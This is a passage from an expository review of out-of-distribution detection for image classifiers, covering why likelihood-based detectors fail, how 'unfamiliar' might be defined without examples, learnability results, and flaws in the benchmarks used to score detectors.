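Each repair fails on some kind of data. The complexity correction reduced detection of noise from perfect to far below chance, and even ROSE, the most consistent of these scores, was barely better than chance on photographed scenes. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, but it includes that method's own weak result on scenes.

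### Is the model at fault, or the method?

Researchers later disagreed about the cause. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) attributed the failure to how flows are built. They found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which are similar in most images, and learn little about what an image shows. Detection improved when they changed the layers to make the flow rely less on these local patterns. On this view, a better design could make the method work.

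Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, argued that even a flawless model would not be enough, because density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres. If the tiles are measured by side length, every size has a density of 0.5. If they are measured by area, a tile with half-metre sides still has a density of 0.5, but one with two-metre sides has a quarter of that, 0.125, although the tiles themselves have not changed. Likewise, storing pixel brightness on a different scale can change which images have the highest density, even though the images carry the same information.

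Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argued in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that estimation error in the models is a more plausible cause of these failures than a mismatch between density and unfamiliarity. They showed that even a very small estimation error can make detection fail, and proved that no method can be guaranteed to beat chance on every possible kind of unfamiliar data.

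The figures from the original experiment illustrate how small such an error might be. A flow trained on house numbers needed 2.06 bits per dimension for new house numbers. A hypothetical model could behave like the CIFAR-10 flow 99.9% of the time and like the house-number flow 0.1% of the time. It would need about 0.001 bits more per CIFAR-10 photograph than the CIFAR-10 flow, far too little for anyone to notice in training. For a house number, it would need at most 10 bits more than the house-number flow, which still comes to about 2.06 bits per dimension. It would therefore assign house numbers a log-likelihood over 4,000 bits higher than photographs, even though only one in a thousand of its generated images would show a house number.

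These positions conflict less than they seem to. If house numbers could never occur in the training distribution, a perfect model would give them zero density however the pixels were rescaled. Le Lan and Dinh's objection matters when unfamiliar inputs are merely rare in the training distribution, because their density ranking then depends on how the pixels are scaled. But real models are imperfect, and the imaginary mixture suggests that likelihood on familiar data, the usual measure of a model's quality, is barely affected by the errors that ruin detection.

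Li and colleagues side with those who fault the method. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x),

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In their simplest example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred at 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a curve of the same width centred at 2. A perfect model of the familiar values separates the two groups with an AUROC of about 86%. A terrible model, with its centre moved far to the left, reaches 92%, because it treats larger values as more suspicious, and that happens to be the right rule here.

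They found the same tension in trained models. When they fitted bell curves to the features of an ImageNet classifier and deliberately made the fit worse, detection of unfamiliar classes steadily improved. Among flows of different sizes trained on faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images first improved and then worsened as the likelihood of new faces increased.

A density model can also capture irrelevant differences. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds would score every dog as far more unusual than any cat. A detector meant to flag other animals would work better if it modelled only how common dogs and cats are. But choosing the right level of detail requires knowing in advance what should count as unfamiliar.

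### A flawed test set

The house numbers in these experiments come from the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) showed that its official training and test images do not follow the same distribution. The paper used the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ. The distance was 3.3 between two random parts of the training set, but 16.7 between the training set and the test set. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

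SVHN's test set appears to contain a larger share of easy images than its training set. A diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN both gave the test images a higher likelihood than the training images, the reverse of what one would expect. When Xiao and colleagues pooled the two sets and split them again at random, the usual order returned. This mismatch hardly affects classifiers, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long.

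Nalisnick and colleagues used the SVHN test images, so the gap of 3,300 bits may be larger than a random sample of house numbers would have given. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. But the choice of test images cannot explain the whole effect, because the same reversal occurred with handwritten digits and clothing and, more weakly, with CIFAR images in a model trained on ImageNet.

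### Diffusion models

Since 2018, diffusion models have overtaken flows and VAEs at generating images. They learn to remove noise added to training images, and can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Their error in removing noise also gives an approximate likelihood.

Models that generate better images still have this problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity also strongly affects the likelihood a diffusion model assigns to it, especially the part of the likelihood that comes from removing small amounts of noise. The paper proposed a likelihood ratio that corrects for complexity and reported results comparable to those of the best methods based on generative models.

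In 2025, Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, a much larger model trained on ImageNet, using its error in removing noise from an image as the score. It detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. The model had never trained on the texture dataset, but the skill it had learned from ImageNet carried over, so it often restored these images accurately, without the large errors that the detector relied on.

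## Can "out-of-distribution" be defined and learned without examples of it?

Every new input differs from the training data in some way, so a detector has to ignore most differences and react to a few. The training data alone do not determine which differences it should react to.

### What stayed the same in training

*Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2021) illustrates the problem with white shapes on a black background. Suppose every training image shows a pentagon at the same angle, and a new image shows one at a different angle. The new image is familiar if judged by class labels, because it still shows a pentagon, but someone who had only the unlabelled images would notice that the angle had never changed before.

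Now suppose the training images show many different shapes, all at one angle, and the new image shows a new shape, a pentagon, at the same angle. The pentagon is unfamiliar if we go by class labels, but without labels it is one more shape in a collection where the shape always varied.

Doorenbos and colleagues propose that, without labels, an input should count as out-of-distribution if it breaks an invariant, a property that stayed constant across the training set. They prefer this to a definition based on rarity, which could exclude a Norwegian Lundehund from a collection of dog photographs just because the breed is rare.

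Real images keep hardly anything exactly constant, so the score weights each property by how steady it was:

s²(x) = Σₖ gₖ(x)² / eₖ,

where gₖ(x) is how far property k of the input x lies from its training average, and eₖ is the average of gₖ² over the training images. Suppose the angle of the training shapes has a standard deviation of 1 degree and their width one of 20 pixels. A rotation of 10 degrees adds 100 to the score, while an extra 10 pixels of width adds only 0.25.

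If the properties are weighted sums of a network's features, this score equals the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average training image. That may explain why the distance works well even without class labels. In four tests, the directions in which the features varied least were the most useful for detection. Directions that together held only 3% of the variance gave nearly the full performance, but when the most variable directions were used first, reaching that level took more than 80% of the variance.

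The same result on a standard test can be a failure or correct behaviour, depending on how "out-of-distribution" is defined. Researchers often train on CIFAR-10 and count a detector as failing if it accepts CIFAR-100 photographs. Doorenbos and colleagues left this pair out of their unlabelled benchmark. The subjects of CIFAR-10 photographs vary widely, so they see no reason for a detector to flag another animal or vehicle. By their definition, an AUROC near 50% on this pair is correct behaviour.

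The invariants also depend on which features someone chose. The angle can be an invariant only if the features record angles. A property can stay constant by accident. If one camera took all the training photographs, its colour cast is an invariant even if it doesn't matter to the task.

### A new viewpoint, a new hospital, a new class

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes a similar point about brightness. Images can become gradually darker or lighter, and nothing in the data fixes the level at which they leave the training distribution. New classes are easier to judge, since a picture of a dinosaur is plainly out-of-distribution for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues let the definition of the distribution depend on the application, so developers have to decide which changes should raise an alarm.

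A detector that flags new viewpoints may make a robot stop for a chair seen from behind, even though the robot's classifier recognises the chair. If the detector ignores new viewpoints, the developers need evidence that the classifier handles them. The classifier's own predictions are also a poor signal of such changes because, as Li and colleagues point out, engineers design image networks to give the same answer when, for example, an object moves within the picture.

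If a detector treats a new hospital as unfamiliar, it should flag every scan from there, including those the network reads correctly, until someone has checked the network at that hospital. If the detector instead ignores the change of hospital, its developers have to assume that what the network learned still applies.

An alarm for new classes depends on how the developers defined the classes, though it seems the easiest kind to justify. A husky belongs to a new class for a breed classifier trained without huskies, but it is an ordinary dog for a cat-dog classifier. The alarm also requires features that separate the new class from the old ones, and the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks lacked such features for dogs.

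*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* suggests calling a set of images out-of-distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 90%, images from a hospital where the classifier is right 93% of the time would count as in-distribution, and images from one where it is right 80% of the time would not. This definition is unambiguous once the threshold is set. But it applies only to sets of images, not to single ones, and measuring accuracy directly requires labels, which images from a new source usually lack.

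### Why nobody can check for covariate shift without labels

Developers can estimate accuracy on a new source without labels if they assume covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. They weight each labelled example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), which is how much more common such inputs are in the new source than in the old one.

Suppose 90% of a hospital's test scans come from adults, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% come from children, with an error rate of 10%. At a second hospital, half the patients are children. To estimate the error rate there, each adult scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each child's scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The estimate is 6%, compared with 2.8% at the first hospital. The method becomes unreliable when the two populations differ greatly. If only one test scan in 1,000 came from a child, each child's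 scan would get a weight of 500, and the estimate would depend largely on chance results in a few scans.

Amodei and colleagues called the covariate shift assumption untestable because it concerns the relation between inputs and labels, while unlabelled data contain only the inputs. Two hospitals with different labelling standards, like those in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, could have identical scans and label them differently, and no analysis of the images would reveal the difference.

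Some other assumptions are easier to test. Suppose developers assume that the proportions of cats and dogs may change but their appearance will not. The new inputs must then be a mixture of the same kinds of cats and dogs as before, so a batch full of airplanes would contradict the assumption, even without labels. But methods that test this need a model of what each class looks like, and they can do very badly when that model is wrong.

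### Estimating an error rate from agreement

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, estimated a model's error on a new source without assuming covariate shift, or even that the new data resemble the old. They assume instead that each input splits into three parts, or views, that are independent once the true label is known. For a patient, the views might be an X-ray, a blood test and a recording of a cough. If three classifiers with independent errors often agree, they are probably right.

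A simple case with two classes shows why agreement is enough. Let aᵢ be the accuracy of classifier i, the same for both classes, and let cᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1. If the errors are independent, then

2 × (share of inputs on which i and j agree) − 1 = cᵢcⱼ.

Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of patients, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8 and the first classifier is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for the second and 70% for the third. Two classifiers would not be enough, because they give only one agreement rate for two unknown accuracies.

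Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates. Steinhardt and Liang illustrate the general form of this ambiguity with a model that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart. If the two digits swapped meanings after training, no one could detect the change from unlabelled data. Their method therefore reports the error under the matching of labels that makes it lowest, which is correct as long as the model's predictions still match the true labels on average.

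The full method handles many classes and estimates the log loss used in training, provided the model adds up separate scores from the three views. The number of unlabelled examples it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes, but not with the size of the input. In a test on handwritten digits, Steinhardt and Liang trained a model on images of ordinary brightness and then dimmed the images to different degrees. With 10,000 unlabelled images, they estimated the model's loss accurately across the range of brightness.

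However, they had built the images to satisfy the assumption, by interleaving pixels from three separate images of the same digit. Natural images rarely split this way. A black cat is black in every part of the picture, so the parts are related even when the label is known. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework, and show that independence within finer categories, such as one way of writing a 4, can be enough. Someone still has to find views that satisfy this weaker condition.

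When networks share errors, the method tends to overestimate their accuracy. Three copies of the same network always agree, so the formula would give each an accuracy of 100%, however bad the network was. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) identifies this dependence as a source of error that affects accuracy estimates from unlabelled data but not those from labelled data. The method also assumes that every input belongs to one of the known classes, so an airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier has no true label for it to recover.

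### Testing a whole batch

A second approach is to check only whether a batch of new inputs comes from the same source as the training data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of doing this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The methods reduced each image to a few numbers, then used a statistical test to compare the new batch with held-out familiar images.

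The best reduction overall was a trained classifier's softmax probabilities. For each class, the test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that class's probability on the familiar and new images. If 10% of the familiar images but 25% of the new ones get a cat probability below some value, the gap at that value is 15 percentage points. With ten classes there are ten tests, and any of them could raise a false alarm, so each must pass a threshold ten times as strict.

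Rabanser and colleagues added noise to images, rotated and shifted them, altered them adversarially, or removed some images of one class. The table gives the share of tests that detected the change, with the false alarm rate set at 5%.

| Change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% |
| Any size, in 10% of the images | 11% | 25% | 54% |

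Large changes are easy to detect with a hundred images, but small ones often go undetected even with a thousand. The last row is more worrying for safety because a deployed system may receive mostly ordinary inputs and a few strange ones. The method also cannot determine whether any particular image is unfamiliar, so it suits a hospital that reviews last week's scans better than a car that must react to the object in front of it.

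These assumptions are much weaker than assuming independent views, but they support a weaker conclusion. The test needs a reasonably random sample from the new source, and successive frames from a car's camera are far from independent. Rabanser and colleagues left that case for later work. The test will also miss a shift that leaves the softmax percentages unchanged or changes only the relation between inputs and labels.

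A detected shift may be harmless. In one experiment, the training data showed a hundred objects from one side and the new data showed them from the other. The test correctly reported a difference, but the classifier recognised the objects just as well. The test even found a harmless difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, the handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

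To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from old, picked the images it labeled new with the highest confidence, and checked the original classifier's predictions on them. This requires correct labels, but only for a small fraction of the new images.

### When is detection learnable?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, worked out when training on familiar data alone can produce a good detector. They call detection learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best available rule as its familiar examples increase, at a guaranteed rate, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration. A rule's error is

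R = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out,

where R_in is its error on familiar inputs, R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts, and α is the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs in use.

They prove that learning requires a "linear condition":

lowest R = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out, for every α from 0 up to 1.

The best rule for the mixture must do as well on each kind of input, familiar or unfamiliar, as a rule chosen only for that kind.

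The condition fails when the two sources overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unfamiliar ones are spread evenly from 1 to 3. Accepting everything is perfect for the familiar inputs, and rejecting everything is perfect for the unfamiliar ones, so the lowest possible error on each source alone is zero. But every rule must make mistakes between 1 and 2. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the lowest possible error is 25%. The right choice in the overlap depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the training data are the same however common they are.

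A detector can still fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose familiar numbers lie from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, unfamiliar ones lie between 1 and 2, and the detector can accept only a single interval. It can classify every familiar input correctly by accepting 0 to 3, or every unfamiliar one by rejecting everything, but no single interval does both, and the lowest error is again 25%. A detector that could accept two intervals would solve this case but fail if the familiar numbers had two gaps.

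Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this impossibility result for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension, under mild conditions. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension, which neural networks of a fixed design generally have, normally guarantees that ordinary classification can be learned, but it does not guarantee this for detection. Similar impossibility results hold when success is measured by AUROC instead of the error rate.

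One positive result is that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result is of little practical help because, with a single familiar class, the detector must be able to represent almost every way of dividing the possible inputs into accepted and rejected. A set of 100 possible inputs can be divided in about 10³⁰ ways, and the number of possible images is vastly larger than 100 even when the images are small.

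In the more practical case of a finite number of training distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each distribution, a single rule is nearly the best for both the familiar inputs and every unfamiliar source that might accompany them. This can hold when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and that different situations need different algorithms.

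### How much a gap helps

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found these results too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in another. They relaxed the definition to let the number of examples needed for a given accuracy depend on the unknown source, instead of being fixed in advance for all sources, and called this non-uniform learnability. They also allowed detectors to use any rule.

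| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable if the number of examples may vary? | Learnable with a number fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width between the sources | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| A known limit on how sharply one source's density changes | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
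| The familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The familiar region is convex, and its inputs have an ordinary density | Yes | No |

The first row shows that detection can be impossible to learn even with unlimited flexibility. Suppose familiar inputs can be any number between 0 and 1 except one, and every unfamiliar input equals that excluded number. However many familiar numbers the algorithm sees, it cannot tell which of the unseen numbers is the excluded one. If it accepts every unseen number, it accepts the excluded one, and if it rejects them all, it may reject almost every new familiar input. This example also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for learning whenever some available rule makes no errors.

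The problem is much easier if there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, if every unfamiliar input is more than 0.1 away from every familiar one, a detector can accept everything within 0.1 of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will reject fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

A limit on how sharply the density changes has a similar effect. If the density p of unfamiliar inputs satisfies

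|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ C‖x − x′‖^γ

for known constants C and γ, and is zero at a training example, then at a distance r from that example it can be at most C·r^γ. With C = 2 and γ = 1, it is at most 0.02 at a distance of 0.01. Few unfamiliar inputs can lie that close, so accepting a small neighbourhood around each training example is safe.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks partly because real data have convenient properties such as these. That is plausible, but a developer with only familiar data cannot check whether there is a gap or how wide it is. The number of examples needed can also be enormous. Covering a line of length 1 in steps of 0.1 takes 10 cells, a square takes 100, and a cube with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions takes 10³⁰⁷². Real photographs fill only a tiny part of that cube, so distance between learned features is more promising than distance between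 pixels, if the features separate the two sources.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fix the failures of detectors built on classifiers. These detectors measure either how unusual an input's features are or how uncertain the classifier is between known labels, and neither is the probability that the input came from another source.

To find out how much of the failure lies in the features, they ran what they call an oracle experiment. They recorded the features that four ImageNet-trained networks produced for familiar and unfamiliar images. They then trained a linear classifier, the oracle, on labelled examples of both kinds and tested it on new ones. A real detector never sees labelled unfamiliar images, so the oracle's AUROC represents the best result that any score based on those features could reach.

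The hardest unfamiliar images were photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand classes. Even the oracle, a classifier trained on the answers, could not separate them cleanly from the familiar images. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible. In a later comparison, it was still above 5% for the largest network, meaning that the oracle misordered more than one in twenty pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image.

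"Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle could draw only a flat boundary through the features of the next-to-last layer. A curved boundary, or features from earlier layers, might separate some images that the oracle could not. The experiment is good evidence that familiar and unfamiliar features overlap, but it does not set a strict limit on every detector that uses the network.

The oracle also did better than the Mahalanobis detector, so the features often hold more information than detectors use. For photographs of textures, plants and animals, much of the detector's error came from feature directions irrelevant to the task. Nobody can pick the right directions without knowing what to look for, which again requires a definition of "out-of-distribution".

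Combining the two kinds of score did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues put the Mahalanobis score and softmax confidence on a common scale and added them. The sum helped some networks on textures but had no clear advantage on the other two datasets. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features, they also have the same logits, so both scores fail.

The strongest reply is that a detector can be useful without recognising everything unfamiliar, if its developers state which shifts it is meant to detect. It can then rely on a difference that those shifts always produce. Doorenbos and colleagues compared ten methods in 73 tests, which included defective factory products, damaged or diseased medical images, and drawings in place of photographs. One method had an average AUROC of 95.7% on factory defects but only 6.6% at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.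 The second figure hardly matters if the method is used only to find factory defects.

In the same comparison, a Mahalanobis detector that used features from an ImageNet network had the best average, 90.1% with the better of two networks. The network had been trained on a thousand varied classes, so its features were not limited to what separates the task's own classes. But the detector averaged only 76.8% on the medical images. Stating a detector's purpose makes it possible to test whether the detector serves that purpose.

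Li and colleagues partly accept this reply, allowing that training on representative examples of the unfamiliar can work. They also want new methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different source. That probability depends on what the other sources produce, so these methods would also need an assumption about the unfamiliar. A hospital could reasonably make such an assumption about scans of the wrong body part, damaged files and images from unapproved machines, but its tests would provide little evidence about how a method handles a fault nobody had listed.

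## Why did good benchmark scores not show that a detector would work?

By 2018, some published detectors had reached AUROCs of 99%. Most such figures came from one kind of test, which was much easier than the job a detector would have to do in a hospital or a car.

### One dataset against another

In the standard test, researchers trained a classifier on one dataset and measured how well the detector's score separated that dataset's test images from the images in a second dataset. They counted the test images as familiar and every image in the second dataset as unfamiliar. Liang and colleagues, for example, compared CIFAR-10 with each of seven other datasets. Five contained cropped or shrunken photographs, either from ImageNet or of scenes, and two contained random noise.

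The test is easy to run because the datasets already exist, and anyone can repeat it. But researchers choose the unfamiliar images in advance, while developers cannot choose what a detector will encounter when deployed. The test contains no familiar objects in new conditions, so a detector could flag every photograph from a new camera without lowering its score. Unfamiliar images are also about as common in the test as familiar ones, and they usually differ from the training data in much more than their subject.

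The result depends heavily on the choice of the second dataset. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistical distance, to measure how much each unfamiliar dataset differed from the training data.

| Unfamiliar images | Distance from training data | FPR@95 with ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Crops of scenes | 0.43 | 20.9% |
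| Crops of ImageNet photographs | 0.40 | 22.7% |
| Shrunken scenes | 0.12 | 45.9% |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 0.10 | 46.3% |
| The other 20 CIFAR-100 classes | 0.06 | 81.1% |

An average over such a list depends on how many easy collections the list includes. The last row is closest to what happens when a working classifier is given a new kind of object.

### OD-test

In 2018, Shafaei and colleagues published a stricter test, OD-test. It uses three datasets so that the unfamiliar images used to grade a detector come from a different source than those used to set it up.

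Suppose the first dataset is CIFAR-10 and the detector uses softmax confidence. The researchers train a classifier on CIFAR-10, then choose the threshold that best separates held-out CIFAR-10 photographs from a second dataset, such as pictures of clothing. They then keep this threshold and measure how often the detector is right on new CIFAR-10 photographs and a third dataset, such as TinyImageNet, a collection of shrunken ImageNet photographs.

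The third step can expose a failure that AUROC misses. If CIFAR-10 photographs mostly get more than 90% confidence and clothing images get about 50%, the threshold might end up at 70%. If the TinyImageNet photographs then get about 80%, the threshold is too low and the detector accepts them all. AUROC would still be high, because they score lower than most CIFAR-10 photographs.

Shafaei and colleagues used each of six datasets as the familiar one, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs of 96 by 96 pixels. Four of them had eight possible unfamiliar datasets, including two kinds of noise, and the other two had seven. That gives 46 pairs for the usual test (4 × 8 + 2 × 7) and 308 triplets for OD-test (4 × 8 × 7 + 2 × 7 × 6). They ran every method on all the triplets, more than 10,000 experiments in total. Each experiment used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so guessing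 would be right 50% of the time.

The clearest result came from a network trained to tell the first dataset from the second. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on new images from those two datasets, but averaged 68% when the unfamiliar images came from a third. If it accepted every familiar image, 68% would mean that it caught only 36% of the unfamiliar ones. It had learned to recognise only the kind of outliers found in the second dataset. In general, the methods with the most freedom to fit the second dataset lost the most accuracy on the third.

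ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. Comparing an image's pixels with those of the nearest training images worked as well as any other method on small, simple images but was close to chance on larger ones. PixelCNN++, a density model, did worse than chance in some settings. Most methods also did much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has the same number and size of images, presumably because CIFAR-100's hundred classes are more varied.

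Some results contradicted earlier comparisons. Monte Carlo dropout beat deep ensembles, and simply comparing an input with the nearest training image also beat them on average. Softmax confidence and ODIN worked better with VGG-16, an older network, than with ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 was the better classifier.

OD-test also has limitations. It uses equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which is unrealistic, and its accuracy measure counts a missed outlier and a false alarm as equally bad. Shafaei and colleagues tested only two network designs and left out the Mahalanobis detector and outlier exposure. All the methods used the second dataset to set their thresholds, which may explain some of the poor accuracy. A threshold chosen to accept 95% of familiar images might have worked better. The unfamiliar images also still came from separate collections, so they differed from the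 familiar ones in incidental ways.

### Tuning on the test

Even with only two datasets, researchers could have kept the test collection out of the detector's design, but Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately on images from each test collection. Each time, they tried 210 combinations of ten temperatures and 21 sizes of image alteration. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generalized ODIN* that both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector therefore had different settings for each unfamiliar dataset. A system in use has one detector, and nobody knows in advance which dataset the next image will come from.

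Liang and colleagues had already addressed this objection by tuning ODIN on one collection and testing it on the others. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets gave identical results. Tuning on the seventh, which contained cropped scenes, raised FPR@95 on shrunken ImageNet photographs from 7.5% to 14.9%.

That check did not include new classes from the training collection, for which the best settings were very different. For the DenseNet trained on 80 CIFAR-100 classes, the best temperature was 1,000 for every outside collection of photographs, but 1 for the 20 held-out classes. The best alteration was also at least ten times smaller for those classes. A developer who tuned ODIN on scenes would therefore have chosen the wrong settings for new kinds of object. It is hard to judge how much this would have worsened detection, since even the right settings caught few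 of the held-out classes, but the Mahalanobis detector's losses without such tuning showed that the effect can be large.

Hsu and colleagues proposed choosing the size of the alteration using only familiar images. They tried six sizes and kept the one that gave held-out familiar images the highest average score. They also redesigned the final layer, and reported results close to, and sometimes better than, those of methods tuned on unfamiliar images. But they fixed the temperature at 1,000 because Liang and colleagues had found, by tuning on unfamiliar images, that large values work well.

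### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives a million inputs and 1,000 of them are unfamiliar. Its detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the rate that FPR@95 allows. The detector catches 900 inputs, misses 100, and raises 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is genuine. At a minute each, a person would need about 850 hours to check them all.

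On a benchmark with 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar inputs, the same detector would raise only 50 false alarms, and 95% of its alarms would be correct. Its AUROC and FPR@95 would be the same in both cases.

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09% for half the alarms among the million inputs to be genuine, with the detector still catching 900 unfamiliar inputs. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 familiar images would produce nine false alarms, so most benchmarks of the time were too small to measure it precisely.

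For this reason, *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) rejected AUROC in favour of average precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine. Average precision averages this share over a range of thresholds, weighting each threshold by how many more unfamiliar inputs it catches than the next stricter one. Suppose a detector ranks four images from most to least suspicious, and the first and third are unfamiliar. Precision is 1/1 at the threshold that catches the first image and 2/3 at the one that also catches the third, so average precision is 83%. Random scoring gets an average precision roughly equal to the share of unfamiliar images in the test, so a high score is harder to achieve when they are rarer.

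### Telling datasets apart by colour

Ahmed and Courville also tested how little information a detector needs to pass the standard test. They fitted three bell curves to the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10 and flagged images whose pixels were unlikely under this model. The model has no information about shapes or objects.

| Images compared with CIFAR-10 | Average precision |
|---|---|
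| Crops of ImageNet photographs | 96.8% |
| Shrunken ImageNet photographs | 99.0% |
| Shrunken scenes (LSUN) | 99.8% |
| Shrunken scenes (iSUN) | 99.2% |
| Crops of scenes (LSUN) | 58.1% |
| One CIFAR-10 class, held out from training | 11.2% |

These scores compared well with those of recent methods on every standard collection except the crops of scenes. Those crops are mostly patches of even colour and texture, and measuring the strength of their edges gave an average precision of about 87.5%. When the unfamiliar images came from a CIFAR-10 class left out of the model's training, the same measurement scored 11.2%, averaged over the ten classes, where random scoring would get about 10%.

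The experiment shows that a detector could score above 95% on most of the standard collections without recognising anything, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector would detect a new kind of object. The experiment does not prove that ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector relied on colour.

Training on outliers from another dataset can make this problem worse. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a network trained this way tends to learn the low-level differences between the two datasets, and may then fail on unfamiliar images from a third. They use a newer kind of benchmark in which the extra training images are unlabelled and some show familiar classes, so the network cannot separate familiar from unfamiliar images just by which dataset they came from.

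### New classes from the same collection

Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should respond only to changes in meaning, and that which changes matter depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms. But a system that recognises objects should still recognise the bed, and it would be a fault if the odd setting lowered its confidence.

They recommended leaving one class out of training, testing whether the detector flags it, and repeating this for every class. Familiar and unfamiliar images then come from the same collection, which removes most of the incidental differences. They used CIFAR-10, the similar STL-10, and five groups of closely related ImageNet classes. Testing on these groups resembles real tasks such as spotting an undiscovered species or an unknown disease.

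| Classes | Random scoring | Softmax confidence | ODIN, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| STL-10 | 10.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| 12 hounds | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| 10 kinds of car | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| 9 snakes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| 6 spiders | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| 6 fungi | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

The figures are average precision. Both detectors beat random scoring in every case, though by only a few points on spiders. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 96% accurate on the classes they were trained on, so high accuracy on familiar images did not ensure good detection. With softmax confidence, average precision was 49.1% when deer were the missing class and only 14.1% when cars were, perhaps because the network was still trained on trucks, which resemble cars.

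Training the network to predict how an image had been rotated, alongside its main task, raised the CIFAR-10 average from 34.9% to 40.2%. Ahmed and Courville had expected such a task to make the network learn more about the overall shape of objects.

Some irrelevant cues remain in these tests. Race cars usually appear on race tracks, and small snakes in people's hands, so a detector may respond to the setting instead of the object. Ahmed and Courville leave out a different class each time, partly so that one such coincidence doesn't determine the result. Their premise also doesn't suit every user. A hospital, for example, may want to reject scans from unapproved machines.

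### Rankings that depend on the test

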